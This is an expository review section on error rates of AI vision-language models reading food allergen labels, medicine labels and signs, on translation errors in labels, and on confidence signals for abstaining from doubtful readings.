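The most careful recent test on food packages comes from South Africa, where draft regulation R3337 would require warning symbols on many foods high in sugar, saturated fat or sodium, and on foods with artificial sweeteners. *Region-Guided Food-Package Evidence Extraction and Abstention-Aware Draft R3337 Screening* (Nagayi, Khan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides from photographs whether a product needs a symbol. An OCR program reads the package first. If anything remains unresolved, the open model Qwen3-VL 8B analyzes the relevant part of the photograph. Fixed rules then produce the verdict.

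Trained staff took an average of nine photographs per product. A blind person with one hand on the packet would seldom photograph it as well. The researchers checked a sample of 65 products by hand.

| What Qwen3-VL read | Correct | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sugar content | 14 of 21 | 67% |
| Saturated fat content | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| Sodium content | 18 of 20 | 90% |
| Whether the ingredients include added sugar | 19 of 21 | 90% |
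| Whether they include added sodium | 17 of 21 | 81% |
| Whether they include added saturated fat | 13 of 16 | 81% |
| Whether they include artificial sweetener | 17 of 17 | 100% |

A nutrient reading counted as correct only if the amount, the unit and the basis, such as "per 100 g", were all right. The model received only the cases that the OCR program had failed to settle, so these error rates are for harder than average labels. The rates also leave out fields where the model gave no usable answer.

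The system's final verdicts were much more accurate than its readings. It reached a verdict on 39 of the 60 products that people could judge from the photographs, and 38 of those verdicts were correct. This is because a misreading often doesn't change the verdict. For example, the model read the sugar in a packet of split peas as 0.7 g per 100 g instead of 2.7 g. Both figures are below the 10 g limit, so the peas needed no sugar warning.

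An allergen warning, by contrast, can be wrong because of a single missed ingredient. If the model misses "whey powder" in a list that mentions milk nowhere else, its answer about milk is wrong. For allergens, the 88% overall accuracy on ingredient questions (66 of 75) is therefore a better guide than the 97% accuracy of the verdicts, though none of the 75 questions was about an allergen.

Nagayi and colleagues also counted false warnings and missed warnings separately. The system gave one false warning and never cleared a product that needed a warning. However, only 37 of the 60 products needed one, and the system declined to judge some of the 60. Even with no misses in 37 products, the true miss rate could be as high as 8%.

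### Missed allergens and false alarms

Overall accuracy combines missed allergens with the much less dangerous false alarms, so an allergen test has to report the two errors separately.

*Real-time food allergen detection using OCR-enhanced machine learning techniques* (2025) does report them separately. In its system, an OCR program reads the label, and a simple classifier then sorts the text into "contains allergens" or "does not contain allergens", so it is not a vision-language model. The researchers first tested several classifiers on typed food descriptions, not photographs.

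| Classifier, tested on typed text | Overall accuracy | Allergen foods missed | False alarms among other foods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, using word counts | 98% | 4% | 0% |
| Logistic regression, using weighted word counts | 96% | 0% | 12% |

The more accurate classifier missed 4% of the foods that contained allergens, while the less accurate one missed none, so a developer who chose by accuracy alone would have picked the more dangerous classifier.

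The paper's main result is 99% accuracy from logistic regression with plain word counts, but there are two reasons to discount it. Average accuracy fell to 91% when the researchers repeated the test on ten different splits of the data. The typed descriptions also included the list of allergens, so the answer was already in the classifier's input. For example, the entry for almond cookies ends with "Almonds, Wheat, Dairy".

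The researchers then photographed 40 real labels, half of them with allergens. They held a phone 20 cm from each package against a plain background, so these were not users' photographs either. They report that the system detected 91% of the packages with allergens, missing about one in eleven, and cleared 89% of those without. The counts don't quite fit together, because the paper gives 36 correct labels out of 40 but only one incorrect one. A detection rate of exactly 91% is also impossible with 20 packages in each group, so the evidence supports nothing more precise than "about 90%".

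Users need to know how often an "all clear" is wrong, which depends on how many of the packages they photograph contain the allergen. Suppose the rates above are right and someone checks 100 packages.

| Packages with the allergen | Missed | Correctly cleared | Share of "all clear" answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 4.5 | 44.5 | 9% |
| 20 of 100 | 1.8 | 71.2 | 2.5% |

Someone who checks every biscuit in the shop would therefore get more false reassurance from the same app than someone who checks only products they already believe to be safe.

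The published examples raise another doubt. When the OCR program read "may contain nuts" on one label, the system answered "contains allergens (nuts)", and the researchers marked this as correct. On another label, the extracted text gave only nutrition figures and a supermarket's name, but they also marked the answer "likely contains allergens" as correct. The system also deletes common words before classifying the text, and standard lists of such words often include "no" and "not". If this system's list does, the classifier can't distinguish "contains no nuts" from "contains nuts".

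No published study appears to have measured how often a vision-language model misses an allergen on packages photographed by blind people or by people with allergies.

### Medicine labels

There is even less evidence on medicines. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite an earlier test by Granquist and colleagues of two reading aids for blind people, Seeing AI and OrCam. Both read every word on printed pages such as magazines, but only 13% of words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. That test predates the use of vision-language models in these tools, so the 13% figure is out of date. But curved surfaces may still be harder to read than flat pages, because a camera can't capture all sides of a bottle at once.

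Jayaraman's test of a phone app, described earlier, used handwritten prescriptions. Most people photograph printed pharmacy labels, which are easier to read, so the result is weak evidence of error rates on those labels.

Users have reported serious errors. One respondent to the survey by Garg and colleagues wrote that a tool had given "completely different names of medicines" from the ones on the packet. A survey like this can't show how often such errors happen.

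No published test seems to report how often a current model misreads each critical field (the strength, the unit and the frequency) on a printed medicine label photographed by the person who takes the medicine. To be reasonably sure that a model misreads fewer than 1% of strengths, researchers would need about 300 readings without an error. Even one misread strength in 100 would be a lot for someone who takes several medicines and checks them every week.

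### Signs

Tests of sign reading are equally scarce. About 10% of entries in the diary study came from people on the move, who asked, for example, what a sign said or where a station entrance was. The researchers counted questions about signs together with other questions about text, so the study gives no separate error rate for signs. One participant had trouble boarding a plane because the app had misread a seat number. Another photographed an office noticeboard, and the app recognised flyers and a map but couldn't read the text from that distance, a common problem with signs but not with packets.

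In Karamolegkou and colleagues' survey of 106 people with visual impairments, respondents mentioned misread signs and symbols among their difficulties with AI tools. Liu and colleagues' test of hard-to-guess text, covered earlier, includes photographs of signs, but its scores don't measure error rates for ordinary signs.

Research on recognising traffic signs for cars doesn't measure how well models read other signs, because those systems typically choose from a fixed list of standard road signs. A pedestrian may need to read a handwritten notice about a broken lift or a temporary sign that closes a footpath. Missing the word "not" can reverse the meaning of either, and there appears to be no published figure for how often models drop it.

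A model can also mislead someone when it has read every word on a sign correctly. If the arrow on an exit sign points left and the model reports that it points right, the error is dangerous. There is some recent evidence on this kind of error because the newest models still make it.

### What the newest models still get wrong

The models tested in the studies of blind people's photographs have all since been replaced. Nobody appears to have repeated those studies with the models of late 2026, so the best available evidence on them comes from general vision benchmarks.

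Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, more than half of which come with a picture. One shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The questions form groups of four close variants, and each model tried every question six times. The researchers used these attempts to calculate a model's accuracy on a single try and the chance that it gets all four variants right four times each, which makes 16 correct answers in a row.

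| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct | All 16 correct, vision questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98% | 92% | 90% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96% | 80% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93% | 74% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 63% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 75% | 26% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69% | 19% | 4% |

The best models now answer these questions very well, but small, cheap ones do not. This matters because an app may use a small model to save time or money, and its user may not know which model is answering.

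Errors also cluster on a few questions. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes fell at random, its 98% success rate would produce 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time, but the actual figure is 92%. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall in the 16-answer score came from questions that a model got wrong on every attempt, and the other half came from questions it got wrong only on some attempts. Asking again about a label would expose only the second kind of error.

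Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. The first kind could lead a model to misread an arrow on an exit sign. Reading text in images was among the models' weakest skills and among the easiest for people. Letting Gemini 4 Carbon reason for longer, by moving it from low to high effort, raised its 16-answer score by 42 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but by only 3 points on vision.

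In 40% of the questions a model failed, its answer was off by one or had a single wrong element. On a medicine label, a single wrong element could mean the right drug at the wrong strength.

Most wrong answers also came without a warning. Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered an alternative in 39% of the cases they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A model that hedged on everything would score 100% on this measure, and Kelly and colleagues didn't check how often the models hedge when they are right, so the higher figure doesn't prove that Anthropic's hedges are more informative.

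None of these percentages is an error rate for labels. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of a panel of slightly older models had failed it, which removed easy reading tasks. The error rate for a clear photograph of a flat, printed label may well be much lower than 2%. People who attempted the final questions got 91% right on a single try, so a sighted helper can also make mistakes.

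*HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions that people find easy, some of them about reading text, also found consistent weaknesses in models. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in a drawing. People got 96% right, while GPT-5.5 got 11% and Claude Fable 5 got 4%. Both models now have successors, and its tasks test perception rather than reading. The results may still be relevant to allergens, because ruling out nuts also means checking everything in the picture.

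### Why the rates can't be pooled

Averaging these results into one error rate for label reading would be meaningless, because each study measures something different.

| Study | What counts as one case | Who took the pictures | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues | An answer to a question about text | Blind and low-vision users | 46% (GPT-4o) |
| Garg and colleagues | The name of a product in a flawed photograph | Blind people | 25% (GPT-4.1) |
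| Nagayi and colleagues | One nutrient value that an OCR program couldn't settle | Trained staff | 23% (Qwen3-VL 8B) |
| Kelly and colleagues | One try at a question that an older model had failed | Not users' photographs | 2% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

Models have certainly improved, but the drop from 46% at the top of the table to 2% at the bottom doesn't measure by how much, because no two rows use the same pictures or the same task. Running a current model on the diary study's photographs would measure the improvement directly.

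An error rate per field is not enough to work out how many people would hear a wrong label. Suppose a model reads each critical field correctly 98% of the time and a medicine label has six of them. If the errors are independent, about 11% of labels contain at least one mistake. If the errors all fall on the same few bad photographs, only 2% do.

The studies' selection methods also bias their results in opposite directions. Garg and colleagues removed pictures that people couldn't identify, so the models look better than they would in a kitchen. Kelly and colleagues made the newer models look worse by removing questions that the older models always got right. Averaging the results wouldn't reliably cancel these biases, because nobody knows the size of either.

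## Errors added when a label is translated

When a user can't read the language on a label, the assistant has to translate the text as well as read it, and translation adds its own errors. It can also hide a misreading, because translation models tend to turn garbled text into fluent sentences.

### Reading first or translating directly

A cascaded system reads the text and passes the transcription to a translation model. An end-to-end system gives the picture to a vision-language model, which replies in the user's language without writing out the original. *Rethinking Multilingual Vision-Language Translation* (2025) explains that the translation model in a cascade can sometimes correct obvious OCR errors using what it has learned about the language, but the translation still depends heavily on the transcription.

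A translation model can introduce an error when it tries to correct a misread word. Suppose a Spanish cereal packet lists "avellana" (hazelnut) and glare hides the two l's, so the OCR program returns "ave ana". Anyone who reads Spanish would see that the word is broken, but the translation model might take it for "avena" (oats). The user would then hear "wheat, oats, sugar", with no hint that hazelnut was missing. An end-to-end model could make the same guess, and it would leave no transcription to check.

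It is hard to tell whether cascades or end-to-end systems are more accurate, because most comparisons change the model along with the design. *Comparative Evaluation of Machine Translation Systems on Images with Text* (Puchol, Gómez González and colleagues, 2026) used pictures of sentences in black Arial type on coloured backgrounds. From German to English, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 41.4 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely the wording matches a reference translation. The best cascade, which combined the OCR program docTR with the language model EuroLLM-9B, scored 39.1. Gemini is probably a much larger model, so the small gap is weak evidence for the end-to-end design.

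*MMTIT-Bench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses pictures that are closer to real labels. Its 1,400 images, in 14 languages, include menus, products and posters, and an AI judge scored each translation. A cascade using a Qwen3 language model did slightly better than an end-to-end vision model of the same family and size when translating into English (66 against 64), but worse into Chinese (65 against 70). A version of the vision model that reasons before it answers scored 74 into English and 78 into Chinese.

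These scores don't measure how often a translation would be dangerous. Each is the average of four marks, for faithfulness, fluency, readability and consistent terminology. A translation with no marks for faithfulness and full marks for the other three would still score 75, well above the cascade's average. No published test appears to count dangerous errors in translations made directly from photographs of food or medicine labels.

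Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) made a fairer comparison in *DocPTBench* by instructing the same model either to translate a page directly or to transcribe it first and then translate the transcription. The table gives BLEU scores for Chinese-to-English translation.

| Model | Typed text | Clean page, direct | Clean page, read first | Photographed page, direct | Photographed page, read first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
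| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54 | 38 | 43 | 33 | 35 |
| Doubao 1.6 Vision | 46 | 34 | 37 | 27 | 30 |
| Kimi-VL | 61 | 32 | 43 | 9 | 16 |

Telling the models to read the text before translating it raised the BLEU scores of all nine on clean pages. It also helped with small models that sometimes copied the text instead of translating it. However, a poor picture lowered scores by more than this instruction raised them. Doubao reads pages well but was the weakest of these three at translating typed text, so a sharper photograph would not have fixed all its errors.

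Software generated most of these "photographs" from clean pages, and they showed full documents such as invoices and academic papers. Some of the loss may come from reading columns in the wrong order, which matters less on a small label. Even so, an assistant that translates labels should probably transcribe the text first, if only because the transcription gives the user the original wording.

### How a small change becomes a dangerous one

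The best-known error involves the English word "once", which means eleven in Spanish. If a program translates the rest of "take once a day" but leaves "once" untranslated, the result reads in Spanish as an instruction to take eleven a day. ABC7 Chicago's *Computer-translated Rx labels often have errors* describes a Spanish-speaking man who took 11 pills of each of his two blood pressure medicines for this reason.

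Other errors come from words that look or sound alike. Reuters' *Drug label accuracy lost in translation* (2010) gives the examples "by the little" for "by mouth" and "two kiss" for "two times". The first probably came from typing "poca" (little) instead of "boca" (mouth). Both errors are harmless if they confuse the reader enough to ask. A more recent error was harder to notice. According to *Lost in Translation* (2024), a pharmacy's computer system translated "inject once daily" on a prescription for liraglutide pens into Spanish as "inject three times a day". The pharmacy dispensed the prescription several times before anyone found the mistake. The label also said to use the medicine every day as directed, which doesn't contradict the wrong frequency.

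The examples below are made up, but the words are ones that appear on labels.

| Original | Correct meaning | Wrong translation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "cucharadita" (Spanish) | teaspoon, 5 ml | tablespoon, 15 ml | Three times the dose |
| "1,250 g" (German) | 1.25 g | 1,250 g | A thousandfold error |
| "Ne donner qu'aux adultes" (French) | Give only to adults | Do not give to adults | A parent takes it for a children's medicine |
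| "Enthält Erdnüsse" (German) | Contains peanuts | May contain peanuts | Someone who accepts traces eats peanuts |
| "frutos secos" (Spanish) | nuts | dried fruit | A missed allergen |
| "amendoim" (Portuguese) | peanut | almond | A missed allergen |
| "manteca" (Argentine Spanish) | butter | lard | Someone with a milk allergy eats it |

Many countries use a comma where English uses a decimal point, so a system that copies "1,250 g" from one of their labels into an English sentence changes the amount from 1.25 g to 1,250 g. A system that misses "qu'" in a French instruction can translate "give only" as "do not give".

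Allergen names vary by region as well as by language. Peanuts are "cacahuetes" in Spain, "cacahuates" in Mexico and "maní" in much of South America. "Manteca" means butter in Argentina but usually lard in Spain, so the right translation depends on where the packet comes from. A model that receives only the transcription may not have that information.

Translators normally leave drug brand names unchanged, which can hide what a medicine contains. Doliprane, sold in France, and Tylenol, sold in the United States, both contain paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen. Someone who takes both may double the dose without realising it. The same brand name can also refer to different drugs. Flomax has been the name of a prostate medicine in the United States and of an anti-inflammatory in Italy. An assistant should therefore report the active ingredient along with the brand, or say that the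 photograph doesn't show the ingredient.

### How often translations are wrong

Most recent studies test translations of hospital discharge instructions, which tell patients what to do at home and often include medicines. The studies start from typed English, so their error rates don't include mistakes in reading text from an image.

AI translation into Spanish is now very good. For *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet translate 100 sets of instructions that doctors had written for real patients. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two medical interpreters reviewed the translations. One reviewer objected to one translation over the choice between "conmoción cerebral" and "concusión" for concussion, but the team judged it acceptable on a second look. Even with no unacceptable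 translations in 100, the true rate of unacceptable translations could be as high as about 3%.

The evidence for other languages is much less reassuring. In *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*, Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) divided 34 sets of instructions from a children's hospital into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Translators who didn't know the source of each version compared professional translations with the output of Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation model. The table shows the share of sections with an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

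| Into | AI translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

Some errors were absurd, such as "changes in poetry" for "changes in sensation" after surgery. Others were easy to miss. One translation kept "I do not feel good" from a patient's action plan but left out the next sentence, which said to take rescue medicines. The figures for professional translations show that human translators make errors too.

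Language models may do better than Azure's translator in these languages, but the evidence is limited. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026) translated four short sets of instructions into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, using the tools available in September 2024. Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate each produced potentially harmful text in three of their 12 translations, and ChatGPT-4 produced none in its 12. With so few translations, ChatGPT-4's true rate could still be above 20%. The harmful errors included mistranslated or unexplained abbreviations, and abbreviations are also common on medicine labels.

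High average ratings can hide rare errors. In *HealMed* (2026), experts rated the accuracy of machine-translated medical text in eight languages at an average of 4.72 out of 5, and Swahili scored lowest. Reviewers then changed about 1% of the words in Spanish and 12% in German, though the German figure includes formatting fixes. These percentages don't separate changes to doses from changes to punctuation.

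Earlier studies of Google Translate found the same gap between languages. Khoong and colleagues reported in 2019 that 8% of its Spanish sentences were inaccurate and 2% were potentially harmful, compared with 19% and 8% of its Chinese sentences. *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* later found similar accuracy for those two languages, but only 67.5% accuracy for Farsi and 55% for Armenian.

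The only study here that tested medicine labels is much older than the others. In 2010, Sharif and Tse examined 76 Spanish labels produced by pharmacy computer programs and found at least one error in half of them, according to a US government summary, AHRQ PSNet's *Accuracy of computer-generated, Spanish-language medicine labels* (2010). There were 13 programs, according to Pharmacy Times. They are long out of date, so the 50% figure is not an estimate for current models.

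All these studies translated out of English. An English-speaking tourist with a Korean packet needs a translation into English, and error rates may differ in that direction. Labels are also shorter than discharge instructions, so they have fewer hard sentences but give less context for an ambiguous word.

### Checking a translation without reading the original

Quality estimation software scores a translation without comparing it with a human translation. It is better at judging general quality than at finding a single wrong word that matters. *Towards Reliable Machine Translation* (2026) notes that this kind of scoring has difficulty with errors that change the facts.

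Back-translation means translating a translated label back into its original language and comparing the result with the original text. If "take once a day" comes back as "take three times a day", at least one of the two translations is wrong.

*Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) compared the two methods in a study of 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. The physicians decided whether to give patients Google's Chinese translations of 28 sentences. Bilingual physicians had judged nine of the translations to carry a moderate or higher risk. The quality estimation software rated two of those nine as consistent with the original.

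Physicians caught serious errors more often with back-translations than with quality estimates. For example, 94% of those shown a back-translation correctly withheld a faulty translation that gave the doses of two antibiotics, compared with 53% of those shown a quality estimate. Across all 28 sentences, however, only the quality estimates significantly improved physicians' decisions, measured by accuracy weighted by confidence. Physicians shown back-translations were better at rejecting bad translations but worse at accepting good ones.

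Unlike those physicians, a person with a foreign label can't read the original language, so software has to compare the label with the back-translation for them. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) describes one way to do this. A language model writes questions about the original, such as how often to take a medicine, and answers them once from the original and once from the back-translation. In tests on translations of COVID-19 information, the average overlap between the two sets of answers, on a scale of 0 to 1, was 0.82 when the researchers added spelling mistakes and 0.50 when they changed the meaning of a word or phrase. Unlike a single quality score, a mismatch also shows which field of the label may be mistranslated.

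A back-translation that matches the original doesn't prove that the translation is right, because the second translation can undo the error in the first. If a program translates "take once a day" as "tome once al día", a Spanish reader will understand it as an instruction to take eleven a day. If the program also leaves "once" unchanged when translating back, the result is "take once a day", which matches the original. Ambiguous words can hide errors too. "Manteca", which can mean lard or butter, can become "lard" and then "manteca" again. Ki and colleagues expect a good translation system to hide errors only rarely, and to cause false alarms at worst. That may hold for most sentences, but it is least safe to assume for words like these, because the program can misread them the same way in both translations.

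*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) gives some idea of the limits of back-translation. The study used it to pick the most suspicious fifth of 3,000 translated passages of Pali, the language of early Buddhist texts. This caught 67% of the major errors, but fewer than a quarter of the picked passages contained one. The figures don't carry over to labels, because the sample deliberately included many risky passages and label text is very different.

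### When both steps fail

Suppose an English label reads "Give 2.5 ml once daily" and the child's parents read only Spanish. The system misses the decimal point and reads the dose as 25 ml, and the translation model then makes the same mistake as in the liraglutide prescription.

| Stage | Text | Amount per day |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Give 2.5 ml once daily | 2.5 ml |
| Transcription | Give 25 ml once daily | 25 ml |
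| Translation | Dar 25 ml tres veces al día | 75 ml |

The reading error multiplies the dose by ten and the translation error multiplies it by three, so the child would get 30 times the right amount. A back-translation would read "Give 25 ml three times a day", which doesn't match the transcription, so the software could find and correct the frequency. But a check that starts from the transcription can't find errors in the transcription itself. After the correction, the transcription, translation and back-translation would all agree on 25 ml once a day, which is still ten times too much.

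Translation also raises the chance of a mistake. If a system reads all the critical fields correctly on 95% of labels and translates them correctly on 93%, and the errors are independent, those fields end up correct on about 88% of labels. A translation can occasionally correct a misreading, which would raise that figure slightly.

### The US rule on human review

In the US, a qualified human translator must review some machine translations used in health programmes. This rule, 45 CFR 92.201, is part of the regulations for Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in certain health programmes, including those that receive federal funds. According to eCFR's *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, review is required when the text is critical to a person's rights, benefits or meaningful access, when accuracy is essential, or when the original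 contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Directions for taking a medicine would normally meet at least the accuracy condition.

The requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. In October 2025, a court struck down other parts of the same regulations, those that extended the ban on sex discrimination to gender identity. LeadingAge, an association of care providers for older people, reports that the health department announced in June 2026 that it would not enforce those parts. IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) describes the ruling as limited to specific provisions, which do not include the language rules.

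The timing of the review is less clear. *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility*, by the law firm McDermott Will & Emery, summarises a letter from the department's civil rights office as asking for review "as soon as practicable". This might allow a hospital to hand over an urgent translation first and check it afterwards, although the regulation contains no such exception.

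The rule applies to the hospital or pharmacy, not to a patient who photographs a bottle at home. Many patients have reason to do that. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it, and Martos and colleagues note that professional translation commonly takes several days. If a pharmacy told customers to use an AI app in place of a translated label, the rule would arguably apply, because the pharmacy itself would be using machine translation.

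### Giving the original beside the translation

An assistant should give the original wording of each critical field next to its translation, so that the user can ask a pharmacist, a shop assistant or a neighbour who reads the language to check it in seconds. Numbers, units and drug names should appear exactly as printed, followed by any conversion, as in "2,5 ml (2.5 ml)". Software can then confirm that every number in the transcription has a counterpart in the translation. This check would catch a changed digit but not a changed unit, such as a teaspoon translated as a tablespoon.

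The assistant should also state whether it is unsure of the reading or the translation, because the remedies differ. If glare hides part of a number, another photograph may help, and the assistant could say, "The label reads either 2,5 ml or 25 ml. Glare covers the space where a comma would be." If the print is clear but the wording is ambiguous, a better photograph won't help, and the assistant could say, "The packet reads 'puede contener frutos secos', which means 'may contain nuts'. The print is clear, but 'frutos secos' can also include dried fruit such as raisins." If the assistant said only that it was 88% sure, the user would not know which problem applied.

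The original wording that an assistant provides is its transcription of the label, so it can be wrong. A sighted traveller who doesn't know the language can still compare it with the package and see, for example, that "25 ml" should be "2,5 ml". This is harder in an unfamiliar script. A blind user can't make the comparison, so the original wording is useful to them mainly when someone else can look at the package.

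## How a system can tell that a reading is doubtful

Many users can't check a reading themselves, so software has to look for signs that the reading may be wrong. Some signs come from the model, such as a low probability for one digit. Others come from outside it, such as a blurred photograph or a barcode that belongs to a different product.

### Coverage and selective risk

A system that can abstain gives each reading a confidence score s between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold τ. It answers if s is at least τ and otherwise withholds the reading. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. A higher threshold usually lowers both.

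*Confidence-Gated Extraction of Handwritten Bengali Land Records* (Munim, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a working system in Bangladesh. A vision-language model drafts records from handwritten land registers, and pages that pass the confidence threshold get a quick human check instead of a full one. The table converts some of the results to counts per 1,000 pages.

| Threshold | Coverage | Selective risk | Wrong pages passed | Correct pages held back |
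|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 13.2% | 132 | 0 |
| 0.965 | 70.2% | 1.3% | 9 | 175 |
| 0.989 | 54.5% | 0.8% | 4 | 327 |
| 0.99 | 52.8% | 0.7% | 4 | 344 |

A threshold of 0.965 holds back 123 of the 132 wrong pages, along with 175 correct ones. Raising it to 0.99 holds back only about five more wrong pages but another 169 correct ones. The best threshold depends on how serious each kind of error is.

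Thresholds don't always work as well on new material. The researchers picked 0.965 because it gave 99% accuracy on registers from one group of villages, but it gave 98.7% on registers from other villages. Even at 0.99, accuracy was below 99% in 5 of 15 villages. Food and medicine labels vary far more than these registers, which were all of one type, came from one district, and resembled the tens of thousands of pages the model had trained on.

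A threshold works only if wrong readings tend to score lower than right ones. Researchers measure this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right reading has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Good calibration doesn't guarantee a good AUROC. If a model is right 90% of the time and gives every reading a score of 0.9, its scores are perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate the right readings from the wrong ones.

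### Signals from the model itself

The cheapest signal is the probability that the model gave each token as it wrote the answer. For an answer of n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the usual score is their geometric mean:

s = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n]

An average of token probabilities can hide one doubtful digit. Suppose a ten-token answer has nine tokens with probability 0.99, and the first digit of the strength has 0.55. The average is 0.93, which looks safe. In a 200-token ingredients list, the same doubtful token would lower the average only from 0.990 to 0.987. A system can avoid this by scoring each critical field separately and using the lowest probability in the field, here 0.55.

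When Munim and colleagues scored fields this way, the lowest token probability gave an AUROC of 0.946 for whole pages, and the mean gave 0.927. The first token's probability gave only 0.525, because the misread digit was often not the first one. The gap between the lowest and the mean was probably small because most fields were short. *Native Association* (2026), a paper on reading players' shirt numbers, also found that the choice hardly mattered for one or two tokens. It notes that closed models' APIs provide no confidence scores by default, so an app built on one may lack this signal.

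Token probability also reflects the language prior. In the earlier example of the 200 mg tablets behind glare, the wrong strength had a probability of 75%. *Can Scene Text Recognition Read Rare Compositions?* (2026) found this pattern in PARSeq, a text-recognition model that writes one character at a time. PARSeq was less accurate on the rarest strings than on more common ones, but its average confidence when it misread them was higher, at 0.93 compared with 0.89. Many of the errors were familiar words close to the printed one. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six pictures that three models got wrong with confidence above 0.99. Their answers didn't change when the researchers removed the relevant part of the picture.

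Letting a model reason before it answers can make token probability a worse signal of a doubtful reading. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested open models on visual questions with and without written reasoning. Reasoning often improved accuracy, but it made token probability worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. By the time the model writes its final answer, the reasoning has already made that answer likely. In one example, a model's confidence rose as its reasoning settled on a length of 3 inches, when the correct answer was 2. The tests covered mathematics, general knowledge and pet breeds, so the size of the effect on label reading is unknown.

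A system can also prompt the model to rate its confidence, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, tested this with 100 food photographs, both clean and degraded in 18 ways. Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, even when its accuracy fell to 22%. Its token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.9 in most conditions. Both models in the study were very small, and the task was to choose one of four dishes. Larger models may rate their confidence more accurately, but Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, found that GPT-4o's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.69 on invoices, about the same as its average token probability (0.71).

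Another approach is to ask the same question several times and measure how well the answers agree. If a is the answer the system would give and a₁ to aₖ are k repeated answers, the score can be:

s = [CA(a, a₁) + … + CA(a, aₖ)] / k

CA is character accuracy, the share of characters that match. This formula is too lenient for doses. If four of five answers are "200 mg" and one is "100 mg", the odd one still matches five of six characters, so the score is 0.97. Counting only exact matches would give 0.8 and is the better measure for a critical field.

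The developer can also instruct the model to answer "I don't know" when it is uncertain. A reply scores 0 if it contains those words and 1 if it doesn't, so there is no threshold to adjust.

The last signal comes from hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer of the model computes while it processes the photograph and writes the answer. Researchers collect the hidden states for many answers that they have marked right or wrong, and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from them whether an answer is right. Training the probe doesn't change the model. A probe needs access to the hidden states, so an app that only sends photographs to a closed model can't use one.

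There is some evidence that a model's hidden states contain visual information that is missing from its answers. *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that simple probes of three models' hidden states recovered how far an object had turned between two pictures more accurately than the models' own answers did.

### How the signals compare

Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, compared all these signals on questions about text in images. They tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Gemma 3 12B, on four datasets: a broad OCR test, a set of charts, maps and web pages, photographs of everyday scenes and documents, and first-person video. They measured abstention accuracy, the share of cases in which the system either gave a correct answer or withheld a wrong one.

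The best probe averages the hidden states over the tokens of the answer. A separate classifier for each layer predicts whether the answer is right, and the final prediction is a vote among the five classifiers that did best on a validation set. The most informative layers were usually in the middle of the model, not at the end.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to say "I don't know" | 42.7% | 50.4% |
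| Asking for a rating from 1 to 5 | 60.4% | 45.5% |
| Amount of attention to the image | 57.3% | 55.9% |
| Similarity between the hidden states of answer and image | 58.6% | 51.5% |
| Training the model to add "I am sure" or "I am unsure" (no video) | 62.8% | 53.9% |
| Agreement among five answers | 64.6% | 71.4% |
| Average token probability | 66.9% | 66.0% |
| A model trained to judge the answers | 72.2% | 66.7% |
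| Probes on hidden states | 75.0% | 72.7% |

Qwen almost never answered "I don't know", so its 42.7% is roughly the share of questions it got right, and a system that withheld every answer would have scored about 57%. Asking Qwen for a rating did barely better, and even the probes made the wrong choice in a quarter of cases.

Yao and colleagues report that probes improved abstention accuracy by 7.6% over the best baselines, but the averages in the table suggest a smaller gain. The probes beat the best alternative by 2.8 percentage points for Qwen, where that alternative was a trained judge, and by 1.3 points for Gemma, where it was agreement.

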